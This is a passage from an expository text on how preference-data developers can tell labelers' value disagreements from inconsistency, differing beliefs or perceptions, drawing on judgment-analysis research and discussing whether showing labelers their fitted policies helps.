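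When labelers compare responses instead of scoring them, we can treat each choice as the sign of a hidden score difference. The formula used earlier for Ana and Ben then converts the correlation into the share of pairs on which two people make the same choice. For a logistic model, R is the square root of V / (V + 3.3), where V is the variance of the labeler's weighted sums and 3.3 is the variance of the model's random component.

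### False agreement and false disagreement

Ana and Ben are perfectly consistent, have opposite priorities, and judge pairs with uncorrelated cues. Their policy similarity is 0.47, so their judgments correlate at 0.47. If Ben were replaced by a labeler with exactly Ana's weights, and both labelers were inconsistent, each with an R of 0.69, their judgments would correlate at 1 × 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.48.

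| | Opposite priorities, perfect consistency | Same priorities, imperfect consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Policy similarity (G) | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Consistency of each labeler (R) | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Correlation of judgments | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Same choice as the other labeler | 66% | 66% |
| Same choice when a pair is repeated | 100% | 66% |

Showing labelers the same pair of responses more than once distinguishes value disagreement from inconsistency, which the agreement rate between labelers can't do alone. If labelers share a policy, are equally erratic and make only random errors, they agree with each other exactly as often as they agree with their own earlier labels.

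Judgment analysts call the case on the right false disagreement, because the two people share a policy but make different judgments. False agreement, in which different policies produce the same judgments, can come from errors as well as from correlated cues. For example, if Ana misreads a pair and picks the shorter response against her own priorities, she agrees with Ben by accident.

If labelers judge some pairs twice, a developer can correct their agreement rate for inconsistency. The InstructGPT labelers agreed on 73% of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.66. If they would have repeated 80% of their own choices, their correlation with themselves would be 0.81, and dividing 0.66 by 0.81 gives a corrected similarity of 0.82. If they would have repeated 90%, the corrected similarity would be 0.70. If they would have repeated only 73%, it would be 1, which would mean that they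 had the same priorities.

R measures how well the fitted policy describes a person's choices, whereas repeat agreement measures how well their earlier choices predict their later ones. Dhami and Mumpower note that repeat agreement sets an upper limit on R. A labeler who repeats 95% of their choices but has an R of 0.6 is consistent, so the low R probably means that the model lacks a cue that matters to them or that they follow a rule that a weighted sum describes badly.

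Consistency also depends on the task. Brehmer and others found in experiments that people judge less consistently when the cues predict the right answer less reliably. Brehmer proposed that people keep adjusting their policies but can't tell from noisy feedback whether the changes helped. A labeler with a low R on ambiguous prompts may therefore have a high R on clear prompts, so developers should compare labelers' consistency only on the same pairs.

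### Policies that converge while judgments don't

As the pairs in Brehmer's experiments worked toward joint judgments, their policies became more similar. But their judgments remained nearly as far apart, because both people became less consistent. They gave up their old policies faster than they learned to apply new ones. By the later cases, inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than differences in policy did.

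Suppose, using invented numbers, that G rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over the discussion while each person's R falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The correlation between their judgments goes from 0.27 to 0.29, and they make the same choice on 59% of pairs both before and after. Someone who looked only at the choices would conclude that the discussion had no effect, even though most of the difference in principle had disappeared.

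Brehmer thought that inconsistency also damages trust. If Ana can't find a pattern in Ben's judgments, she can't attribute their disagreement to a difference in policy. Brehmer predicted that people in this position will almost inevitably suspect "hidden sinister motives", in a passage that Doherty and colleagues quote from the 1976 review. The comparable mistake in preference labeling would be to treat an honest but inconsistent labeler as careless or dishonest.

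Later experiments don't all show the pattern Brehmer found. In McCarthy's 1977 study, pairs became both more similar and more consistent over time. Consistency mattered more to agreement than policy similarity did at the start, but the two mattered equally by the end. McCarthy studied people who already differed instead of training them to differ, so Brehmer's result might partly reflect the difficulty of dropping a policy learned in the laboratory. But Alexander (1979) did train participants first and also found that consistency rose. Holzworth (1983) found that agreement increased while policy similarity did not. Brehmer's result may therefore not hold when labelers discuss their differences, so it is worth checking for.

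Summers, Ashworth and Feldman-Summers (1977) studied judgments about solutions to societal problems, where we might expect values to differ. The participants received no training and never spoke to each other, and the researchers paired their answers at random. According to Dhami and Olsson's summary, policy similarity was high, consistency was lower, and the limit on agreement came from inconsistency. The unmodeled part was negligible. This is a clear example of false disagreement among people whom nobody had taught to differ. It doesn't show that value differences are usually small, because the participants came from one group and may have had similar outlooks to begin with.

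### Inconsistency in current preference data

Most preference datasets contain no repeated pairs, so nobody can say how much of their disagreement comes from inconsistent labeling. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets that record who gave each rating. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to measure how close prompts were in meaning, with a similarity threshold of 0.9 for PRISM and a looser 0.7 for PluriHarms, which has no exact repeats. They counted a person as inconsistent if their ratings of two near-identical items differed by at least 15 points.

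| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median person | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference between the two ratings | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The researchers examined 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs more closely, and the ratings in those 44 differed by 35 points on average. If the other inconsistent pairs were similar, the average difference across all 683 pairs could be at most about 19 points, even if every remaining pair fell just short of the threshold. The PRISM rates should therefore be treated as rough.

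The PluriHarms rate overstates the problem for a different reason. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some of the differences in ratings were justified. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, 12% differed by 16 to 30 points, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms, but rated a reworded version at zero.

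In each of the 44 PRISM cases, a participant gave different ratings to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 were "non-attitudes", ratings of content about which the person had no real preference. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to preferences people formed on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled.

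These ratings probably exaggerate how inconsistent people's choices are. PRISM participants rated several responses together, so the same greeting could deserve a higher score beside three poor answers than beside three good ones. A preference label records only which response the person preferred. If someone rates two responses at 90 and 80 one day and at 60 and 50 the next, both ratings are inconsistent by the 15-point rule, but the preference is the same.

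In PluriHarms, however, less consistent people tended to give lower harm ratings. Those with above-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone whose ratings are all near 100 has little room to vary. Demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer couldn't screen for inconsistency with a background questionnaire.

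### Policies that change during the work

A labeler can also apply one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon. Suppose a labeler uses Ana's weights before lunch and Ben's afterwards, and never makes an error. A single fit to the whole day gives accuracy and brevity equal weights and an R of 0.86, which wrongly suggests that the labeler is moderate and slightly careless. If pairs were repeated within the same half of the day, the labeler's judgments would always match, but if they were judged once before lunch and once after, the judgments would match on 66% of pairs.

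Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose auditing preference data for such changes. They hypothesize that labelers who work under sustained strain, for instance after reading many prompts about abuse or self-harm, start to favor responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people in that state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a comforting response by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a response that would have won 50% of the time wins 53%, and the fitted score gap grows by 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift.

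Shared conditions also make the usual agreement checks less useful. If everyone on a team is under the same strain, their choices may shift together, so their agreement may stay the same or even rise. Shared errors also reduce the benefit of adding labelers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 labelers in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within teams, provide as much information as about 48 independent labelers.

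There is no direct evidence yet that this happens in preference labeling. The documented cases of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and the numbers in the example are illustrative. But a company that records who labeled what and when could easily test the proposal. It could estimate each person's recent exposure from the share of distressing prompts they had just seen, and calculate session length and breaks from timestamps. The hypothesis would gain support if preferences drifted with exposure after the company accounted for prompt topics, model version and guideline changes, and lose support if they stayed stable.

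### Why different weights may not mean different values

Even if repeated pairs rule out inconsistency, and Ana's and Ben's weights are stable over time and differ by more than estimation error can explain, their values may still be the same. A fitted weight on a feature of the text reflects both how much the labeler cares about some quality and how strongly they take the feature as a sign of that quality.

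For example, Ana and Ben may care equally about accuracy, with a weight of 1. Ana assumes a response with citations is one standard deviation more accurate than one without. Ben has caught chatbots inventing citations and assumes an advantage of only 0.2 standard deviations. Their fitted weights on citations are 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. But the fitted weights would also be 1 and 0.2 if Ben shared Ana's assumption about citations and cared one-fifth as much as she does about accuracy. Collecting more choices about citations cannot distinguish these explanations, no matter how many are collected.

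The weights on other cues can help tell a difference in values from a difference in belief. If Ben cares less about accuracy than Ana does, he should also give less weight to every cue he takes as a sign of it, such as specific dates and careful reasoning. If only his weight on citations is low compared with Ana's, a difference in belief is more likely. The comparison should use ratios between weights, so that a difference in consistency doesn't distort it.

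Factual beliefs can also concern what happens after someone reads the response. Two labelers who care equally about preventing harm may disagree about a medical warning because one thinks readers will heed it and the other thinks they will skip it.

Differences in perception arise earlier, when the labeler reads the response. One labeler may find a sentence condescending that another finds friendly. If the developer uses independent raters to measure condescension and Ben doesn't perceive it where they do, his fitted weight on it will be near zero, even if he dislikes condescension as much as anyone.

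Labelers may also be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so repeated pairs won't reveal the problem. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that a question doesn't measure the same thing in everyone who answers it. It is sometimes hard to distinguish from a value difference, because people may fill gaps in vague guidelines with their own priorities. For example, someone may read "helpful" as "informative" because they value information.

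In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues also sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. These categories are a useful starting point, but they mostly describe differences between the responses rather than between the labelers. When a prompt is underspecified, labelers with the same values may guess differently what the user wanted. Labelers may disagree over a refusal because they have different views about how much freedom users should have, or because they have different beliefs about how dangerous the information is. With annotation errors, one labeler may have spotted a mistake that the other missed. Style is the heading most likely to involve taste, but even there, labelers may prefer longer answers because they believe them to be more complete.

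### Separating facts from values in Denver

The best-known attempt to separate these sources of disagreement dealt with a 1974 dispute over whether the Denver police should replace their standard round-nosed ammunition with a hollow-point bullet. The police chief argued that the new bullet flattened on impact, making it more likely to stop someone from shooting back and less likely to pass through them or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused worse injuries. Both sides kept to their positions through public hearings and recruited ballistics experts to support them.

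Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in 1976, concluded that both sides were mixing a question of values, what a police bullet should accomplish, with a question of fact, what each bullet does. Politicians and ballistics experts were making amateur judgments in each other's fields. Because everyone argued for or against particular bullets, nobody could tell which part of an argument was about facts.

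According to Dhami and Mumpower, the researchers separated the questions in three steps. They first asked the policymakers which effects mattered, and arrived at stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. They then asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those effects, without asking which bullet the police should use. Finally, they combined the experts' ratings, giving each effect equal weight. This identified a bullet neither side had been arguing for, which had more stopping effectiveness than the standard bullet and was less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it.

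A preference label mixes facts and values in the same way. When a labeler picks one of two answers about drug interactions, the choice depends on which answer they think is correct, how much harm they expect from an error, and how they weigh that harm against clarity or length. Under the Denver procedure, a pharmacist would rate both answers for accuracy and risk, and labelers would judge only how much accuracy and risk should matter relative to other qualities.

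The case is less conclusive than its reputation suggests. The researchers chose equal weights, which didn't resolve whether stopping a gunman matters more than sparing them a serious injury. The recommended bullet was acceptable partly because it improved on the old one in every respect the policymakers had named. Many disagreements about AI responses have no such option. A response can't be both half as long and more detailed, so someone still has to choose between brevity and detail once the facts are settled. Separating facts from values also depends on everyone trusting the experts, which is harder to achieve for political questions than for the width of a wound.

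### A test for each explanation

The developer should run the cheapest tests first, but some tests depend on the results of others. For example, the developer should check that two people mean the same thing by "helpfulness" before comparing their ratings of it.

| Order | Explanation | Test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconsistency | Repeat some pairs | Labelers agree with each other about as often as with themselves |
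| 2 | A policy that changes over time | Repeat pairs within and across sessions, and fit early and late choices separately | Repeats match within sessions but not across them, and the weights shift |
| 3 | Different readings of the guidelines | Replace the general criterion with a specific question | Choices converge |
| 4 | Different perceptions | Have the labelers rate the attribute, then show everyone the same measured value | Ratings differ at first, and choices converge once everyone sees the same value |
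| 5 | Different factual beliefs | Supply checked facts, or ask for estimates and exchange them | Choices converge |
| 6 | Different values | Offer trade-offs in which the labelers accept the same description and facts | The difference remains, and recurs on a later day |

*Inconsistency and change over time.* These tests need only repeated pairs and timestamps. If repeat agreement is high but R is low, the developer should look for missing cues before running the later tests, which assume that the fitted policies describe the labelers reasonably well.

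To check whether labelers read the guidelines differently, the developer can ask them to explain the criterion in their own words before they judge anything. Asking for reasons after a choice is less reliable, since people often justify choices they didn't make. A more direct test is to replace "Which response is more helpful?" with "Which response gives the user more of the information they asked for?" on some of the disputed pairs. If Ana and Ben then agree, they have the same idea of what is informative. To find out whether they had only misunderstood the guidelines, the developer also has to ask them whether information should be the criterion. If Ben says that comfort matters more, they disagree about what the guidelines should prioritize, which may be a disagreement about values.

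With many labelers, the developer can also use differential item functioning, a statistical check for questions that two groups answer differently even though they answer the rest alike. If two groups judge accuracy, length and tone the same way but disagree on "harmlessness", they may be interpreting that word differently.

*Perception.* *A Theoretically Based Review of Theory and Research* (Hammond, 1986) distinguishes tasks in which people must measure a cue themselves, such as the wrinkles in a photographed face, from those in which the researcher gives them the measurement, which removes any ambiguity of perception. For preference labels, the developer could display each response's word count, or a note that independent readers found one response condescending. If Ana's and Ben's weights on the attribute then converge, they had probably been perceiving it differently.

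Showing labelers numbers can change how they judge, as well as what they perceive. Hammond expected people to judge more analytically when given measured values, and cited a study in which trained accountants rated bonds more accurately from cartoon faces that encoded the financial data than from the figures. Displaying a word count may also make length seem more important. The developer should therefore first compare the labelers' own ratings of the attribute, collected on responses they haven't just chosen between, because the choice could influence the ratings.

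When two labelers may disagree because they hold different beliefs about a claim that someone can check, the developer shows both of them the result from a fact-checker or a specialist and asks them to choose again. But if Ben distrusts the specialist, his choices won't change and the disagreement will look like one about values. If he goes along with whatever he is shown, his choices will change although his beliefs haven't. Asking him before and after how likely he thinks the claim is to be true helps to detect both problems.

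Many relevant facts are unknown, such as how many readers will act on a warning, but the developer can still test whether labelers disagree because of their estimates by swapping those estimates. Suppose Ana thinks a 50-word warning would prevent harm to ten readers in a thousand, and Ben thinks it would prevent harm to one. Both consider 50 extra words worthwhile if they protect at least five readers in a thousand, but not if they protect fewer. Ana therefore chooses the response with the warning, and Ben chooses the one without. If Ben applied the same rule to Ana's estimate, he would choose the warning too. They therefore disagree about how many readers the warning would protect, and the developer can establish this without knowing the right number.

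*Values.* A difference that remains after the earlier tests may still not be a difference in values, because the developer may have missed a cue or tested the wrong belief. Evidence for a value difference comes from a trade-off that both labelers understand in the same way but decide differently. For example, the developer could show them two answers that both consider accurate, equally polite and suited to the request, one of which has an extra example and takes a minute longer to read. If Ana keeps choosing the answer with the extra example and Ben keeps choosing the shorter one, on several topics and again a week later, they probably want different things. The evidence is stronger if, when asked directly, each states the same preference that their choices showed.

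### Measuring how much each explanation accounts for

A disagreement can have several causes at once. In a hypothetical case, Ana and Ben agree on 62% of pairs, and each repeats 80% of their own choices. If their policies were identical, they would agree on about 80% of pairs, 18 points more than they do. Asking a more specific question raises agreement to 67%, providing measured attributes then raises it to 71%, and providing checked facts raises it to 74%. Together these steps close two-thirds of that gap, and a difference in values could account for at most the remaining six points on these pairs. The similarity between the two policies, corrected for inconsistency, rises from about 0.46 to 0.85.

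Some labelers should judge the pairs again without any new information, because people change their answers on a second reading anyway. The developer should also repeat some pairs at every stage, since clearer questions and better information may make people more consistent, which raises the ceiling. The share of disagreement attributed to each explanation depends partly on the order of the stages. If a false claim also makes a response seem more detailed, correcting the fact first would remove some of the difference that this example attributes to perception.

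The tests also need more data than two labelers can easily provide. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate of 62% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, nearly as large as the steps in the example. It makes more sense to run the later tests on groups of labelers with similar fitted policies, and only on the kinds of pairs where the groups disagree. Testing every labeler individually is worthwhile only if the developer intends to treat each one differently.

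## Showing labelers their own and each other's policies

Once a developer knows how Ana and Ben weight accuracy and brevity, it can show them those weights. Psychologists call information about how a person makes judgments "cognitive feedback". Outcome feedback, by contrast, gives the right answer after each judgment. In 1965, Todd and Hammond tested cognitive feedback on people learning to predict an outcome from several cues, over eight blocks of 25 judgments. Dhami and Mumpower report that some participants were told how accurate they had been, how heavily they relied on each cue and how well each cue predicted the outcome. These participants became significantly more accurate than those who received only the right answers.

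That result is less promising for labelers than it sounds. Todd and Hammond gave several kinds of information at once. Later experiments tested them separately, and the kind that improved accuracy is mostly unavailable when labelers disagree about values.

### The three parts of cognitive feedback

In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided cognitive feedback into three parts. The examples below are for a labeler who judges whether responses are true.

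| Part | Contents | Example | Needs a criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task information | How the cues relate to the right answer and to each other | Responses with exact dates are usually true, but confident ones are no truer than others | Yes, except for correlations among the cues |
| Cognitive information | The person's own weights and consistency | This labeler relies heavily on a confident tone | No |
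| Functional validity information | How well the person's judgments match the right answers | This labeler's judgments correlate at 0.4 with the fact-checkers' findings | Yes |

The review suggested that task information was responsible for the gains in accuracy. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested this directly. They asked 133 undergraduates to predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of four combinations of feedback, or none, and made the predictions again.

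All the groups that received task information did better than the group without feedback, and adding either of the other parts of the feedback brought no further gain. Students who received only cognitive information did no better than those without feedback. This makes sense, because students can learn that they rely mostly on batting averages without learning whether batting averages predict wins.

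With about 27 students per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from cognitive information. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues repeated it with 323 students in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (1994), and again found that task information was necessary for improvement. But every student in the second experiment received some feedback, so it couldn't test whether cognitive information alone is slightly better than no feedback. A 2008 meta-analysis that Dhami and Mumpower cite also found task information more useful than feedback about a person's policy alone.

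The students in the 1992 experiment reported similar reactions to every kind of feedback, including how understandable and helpful it was. A developer therefore can't tell whether a profile improves labelers' judgments by asking them if it was useful.

### When there is no right answer

A question such as whether a correct response is too blunt has no criterion, so the developer can't tell labelers how much weight bluntness should have or how close they are to the right weight. The developer can still give them one kind of task information, the correlations among the cues. Ana and Ben might learn, for example, that they usually agree because the more accurate response in their pairs is usually the shorter one. The baseball experiments didn't test this kind of information separately.

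The developer could create a criterion from its guidelines. If the guidelines put truthfulness above brevity, it can show labelers how far their weights depart from that priority. This is a reasonable way to train people to apply a standard, but it makes their later labels weaker evidence of their own values. Dhami and Mumpower note that researchers have used expert judgment as the criterion when no objective outcome was available, but experts have no special authority on how blunt a response should be.

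Success in learning tasks may also carry over poorly to labeling. Adelman found, in *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties*, that cognitive feedback beat outcome feedback when the content of a task gave people no information about how its cues worked. But labelers already know what accuracy and length are, and most have opinions about how much each should matter.

Despite the baseball result, seeing their own weights may still help labelers with value questions, where the aim isn't to predict an outcome. A labeler who thinks accuracy should come first, but discovers they have been rewarding length, can compare their choices with their own standard. The baseball students had no such standard, since only the win totals could show which weights were right.

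There is some evidence that feedback helps people apply their policies more consistently. *Cognitive Feedback in GDSS* (Sengupta and Te'eni, 1993) is a study of software that supports group decisions. In it, 90 students in groups of three rated job applicants based on work experience, test scores and education. Half the groups saw how much weight each member gave these factors and how consistently each member applied those weights. Across four blocks of ten applicants, average consistency stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 in those groups and between 0.70 and 0.85 in the others.

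The difference is large, but the procedure may have inflated it. The screen also displayed the rating each member would have given by following their own weights exactly, and members could revise their ratings before the researchers measured consistency. Anyone who copied the displayed ratings would have looked very consistent. With only ten ratings to fit three weights, an ordinary regression would also find an average consistency of about 0.55 in completely random ratings, so both groups' scores are probably too high.

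### POLICY and its successors

Hammond and Brehmer built an early tool for showing people their judgment policies, an interactive computer program called POLICY (originally COGNOGRAPH). Hammond, Klitz and Cook (1977), in *How Systems Analysts Can Provide More Effective Assistance to the Policy Maker*, describe how its third version would work for a politician choosing an energy policy:

1. The program presents a series of random packages of measures. Each package specifies, for example, the rate of energy growth, the year when oil and gas prices will be deregulated and the amount of conservation.
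2. The user rates each package on a 20-point scale.
3. The program fits a weighted sum to the ratings. It immediately displays the weight of each measure, a graph of how the rating changes as that measure increases, and the user's consistency.
4. The user can change any part of the fitted policy and compare it with other people's.

In one sample display, conservation has a weight of 0.36, nuclear development 0.28 and energy growth 0.23, and the user's consistency is 0.93. The users were invented, so the paper demonstrates the program without testing it. In 2008, Dhami and Olsson cited a 1988 chapter for the remark that nobody had tested POLICY's effectiveness. Sengupta and Te'eni tested a similar display, but it didn't let people edit their weights directly.

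Another sample display compares two invented politicians with President Carter. Hammond and colleagues estimated Carter's weights from a newspaper report and, to keep the example simple, gave all three policies a perfect consistency of 1.00. They describe these as estimates and assumptions. On the screen, however, Carter's policy looks just like one fitted to a long series of real ratings, so a labeler who sees only the bar chart can't tell how much evidence is behind it.

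### What to show a labeler

*Weights.* A chart of weights is compact, but it needs error ranges. Suppose Ana's weights are 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on brevity. With 110 pairs, and under the assumptions used earlier to calculate sample sizes, each weight would have a margin of error of about 0.4 either way. The developer could tell her that accuracy probably matters more to her than brevity, but not that it matters exactly four times as much. The developer should also chart her raw estimates, not the shrunken ones.

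Most labelers will find their consistency easier to understand as repeat agreement ("You made the same choice on 17 of 20 repeated pairs") than as a correlation. Sengupta and Te'eni's display also compared individual ratings with the fitted policy. In their example, a member rated two applicants at 3, although the member's weights implied a 6 for the second. For preference labels, the developer could point out choices that go against the labeler's fitted policy and ask about them instead of marking them as errors, because the labeler may have noticed something that none of the measured cues captures.

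*Similarity to others.* Sengupta and Te'eni used a bar for each pair of group members to show how well their policies matched. Policy similarity depends on the response pairs being judged, so the display should state which response pairs it covers. It could also give the expected agreement rate on a set of response pairs with different cue correlations.

The developer can also show Ana and Ben pairs of responses where their policies favor different responses, which may be the easiest display to understand. The best pairs are those where both have clear but opposite preferences. If one response is a standard deviation more accurate and a standard deviation longer, Ana favors it by 0.6 and Ben favors the other by 0.6. If the more accurate response is only 0.3 standard deviations longer, Ana favors it by 0.74, but Ben favors the other by just 0.04 and might easily change his mind. Ranking the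 pairs by the weaker of the two preferences puts the clearest conflicts first.

Real pairs also let labelers check the profile. If the fitted policy predicts that Ben will prefer the shorter response and he doesn't, he can point to what the model missed. But a page that shows only conflicts exaggerates disagreement, so Ana and Ben should also see how often they agree and a few pairs on which they agree.

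### How the arithmetic changes the picture

People usually want to know what share of their judgment each cue accounts for, which can be calculated in more than one way. Sengupta and Te'eni squared each coefficient and divided it by the sum of the squares. In their example, the coefficients are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, which gives shares of 19%, 76% and 5%. Dividing each coefficient by their sum without squaring gives 29%, 57% and 14%.

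| | First cue | Second cue | Third cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share without squaring | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| Share after squaring | 19% | 76% | 5% |

Without squaring, the second cue counts twice as much as the first. After squaring, it counts four times as much, and the third cue nearly disappears. A labeler who sees the squared version might reasonably conclude that they ignore the third cue.

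Squaring the weights also makes labelers look more different from each other. Suppose one labeler has a weight of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on brevity, and another has the reverse. Squaring changes their shares for accuracy from 60% and 40% to 69% and 31%. The gap nearly doubles, from 20 points to 38, although neither labeler's choices have changed.

The unsquared shares compare how far the judgment moves when each cue changes by one standard deviation. The squared shares show how much of the variation in the policy's predictions comes from each cue, provided that the cues are uncorrelated. Labelers who ask how much they care about something probably want to know how far it moves their judgment, so the unsquared version is a better default. Both versions are legitimate, but the developer should use the same one for everybody and explain it in a sentence.

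Shares can also hide the direction of a preference. In one of the POLICY displays, two invented politicians have weights of 0.14 and 0.19 on nuclear power, so their bars look similar. But the first politician wants more nuclear power and the second wants less, which the display shows only as an abbreviation in a separate column. A labeler who likes long responses and one who dislikes them could also get similar bars. Drawing positive weights to the right of a center line and negative ones to the left avoids the problem.

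The choice between graphs and numbers seems to matter less. In their 1994 experiment, Balzer and colleagues gave half the students graphs and half numbers or text, and gave some students a more elaborate version of the feedback. Neither choice had much effect on the students' performance or reactions. With about 160 students per format, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Squaring the coefficients changes the information itself, which that experiment did not do. A developer should therefore choose the right numbers before working on the design of the chart.

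### How a profile can do harm

Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi showed in a 1996 meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, that feedback often doesn't help, though psychologists had long assumed that it almost always does. In a later summary, *Feedback Interventions*, they report on 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on their performance and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance on average but reduced it in more than a third of the comparisons.

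That figure doesn't predict how feedback would affect labelers, because some of the negative results must be due to chance, and much of the feedback people ordinarily receive consists of grades and appraisals, which differ from a chart of cue weights. Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is more useful. They argue that feedback changes what people pay attention to, and works less well when it draws attention away from the task and toward the self. Thinking about oneself uses mental resources and can provoke emotions that interfere with the work, particularly on complex tasks. They found that even praise made feedback less effective.

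Telling Ben that he is less consistent than most of his colleagues would probably make him self-conscious. Showing him six pairs in which he chose a response with a serious error because it was short keeps his attention on the responses. Signs that a profile has made labelers self-conscious include slower choices, lower repeat agreement and comments about their scores instead of the responses.

A labeler may also try to raise their consistency score, and the easiest way is to ignore everything their fitted policy leaves out. If Ana used to mark down responses with false dates, and the developer's cues don't capture false dates, she can raise her score by no longer checking them. Her labels would then fit the model better but be less useful for training.

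Showing labelers the group's average weights creates a different problem. In the learning experiments, participants saw the correct weights beside their own and had good reason to copy them. If a chart puts the average in the same position, labelers may treat it as correct too. Paid labelers may also conform if they think the company drops people who disagree with the majority.

Suppose Ana and Ben each move halfway toward the average of their weights. Ana's weights become 0.65 and 0.35, and Ben's become 0.35 and 0.65. If the cues are uncorrelated, their agreement rises from 66% to 81%. The developer might count this as a success, although neither labeler has learned anything about the responses and the data now understate their disagreement. To detect conformity, the developer can show the average to a random half of the labelers. If their weights move toward it and the other half's don't,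 the display is probably the cause.

Labelers may also accept a wrong profile. A profile is harder to check than the swapped responses in the choice-blindness experiments, because it summarizes hundreds of choices. A labeler who believes a false profile may then start judging as it describes, so their next choices would appear to confirm it.

### Checks before relying on a profile

Labelers should make their choices and state their priorities before they see any profile. Sengupta and Te'eni followed this order for the ratings. In each block, every member rated all ten applicants alone before seeing what the others had done. The developer should keep the original labels as the record of what people preferred and store any revised ones separately.

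Labelers should also judge again in private afterwards. In Hammond's standard experiment, as Dhami and Olsson describe it, two people announced their individual judgments, agreed on a joint one, and then each reconsidered the case in private. When Ben adopts Ana's view in front of her, he was being polite if he returns to his own view when he is alone, and has more likely changed his mind if he keeps hers.

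The developer can randomly assign labelers to see their real profile, a sham profile or no profile. A good sham is the real profile of another labeler with clearly different priorities, because a profile similar to the recipient's own would be partly true. If labelers accept the sham as readily as the real profile, their acceptance isn't evidence that a profile is accurate. If their later choices move toward the sham, seeing the profile is changing the policies it was supposed to describe.

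A test needs about 80 labelers in each group to have 80% power to detect a difference between 80% acceptance of real profiles and 60% acceptance of shams. A team of 40, about the size of the one that worked on InstructGPT, is too small for that, but the developer could instead show each labeler two profiles, their own and a colleague's, and ask which is theirs. If all 40 were guessing, the chance that 28 or more would choose correctly is less than 1%. This version also involves no deception. If the developer does use shams, it should tell the recipients the truth afterwards and exclude from the training data any labels they made while they believed the sham was real.

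Kluger and DeNisi recommend combining feedback with goals people have set beforehand, because this keeps attention on the task. For a value question, the goal can be the priority the labeler stated at the start. If Ana said that accuracy should outweigh length, the developer can show her the pairs in which she chose a longer, less accurate response and ask whether she stands by those choices. She may decide she made mistakes, or that her stated priority was too simple. Agreement with colleagues shouldn't be the goal, because labelers can reach it by copying the average.

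*New pairs with unmeasured flaws.* Kluger and DeNisi also advise anyone who introduces feedback to test whether it works. The developer can have labelers judge new pairs about a week later, including some responses with errors that the measured cues don't capture, such as a false date or a wrong calculation. If labelers who saw their profiles catch fewer of these errors than labelers who didn't, the profiles are making the labels worse, even if measured consistency has gone up.

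## Whether showing policies increases agreement

Labelers might agree more often after seeing each other's judgment policies, but they might also agree more after an ordinary conversation or after seeing how the others chose. Isolating the effect of the policies requires a comparison group that has the conversation and sees the others' choices but not their policies. Few of the experiments on this question had such a group. The experiments date from 1973 to 1999, so none involved AI responses.

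### What people achieve by talking

In the standard laboratory experiment, pairs of people trained to judge differently saw the right answer after each case, and their own judgments usually stayed nearly as far apart as at the start. McCarthy (1977), in *Some Situational Factors Improving Cognitive Conflict Reduction and Interpersonal Understanding*, blamed the procedure, arguing that people who keep seeing the right answer adapt to the task instead of to their partner.

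McCarthy recruited people who already held opposing views, gave them no right answers, and let each pair decide whether to make a joint judgment. The partners only talked, and their disagreement fell considerably. Dhami and Olsson note that the discussions got shorter as the cases went on. The participants kept the agreement they had reached when they later judged another series of cases in private.

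McCarthy's study is the closest match to Ana and Ben in the older literature, because the differences between people were real and nobody could look up who was right. In 1969 the psychologist Leon Rappoport warned that this kind of research would remain a laboratory exercise until someone showed that naturally acquired differences behave like trained ones. McCarthy's pairs moved toward agreement more easily than the trained pairs had.

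But McCarthy didn't show anyone their weights, so the experiment didn't test whether cognitive feedback works. It shows how much people can achieve without it. If labelers look at each other's profiles, discuss them and then agree more, the discussion alone may account for the improvement.

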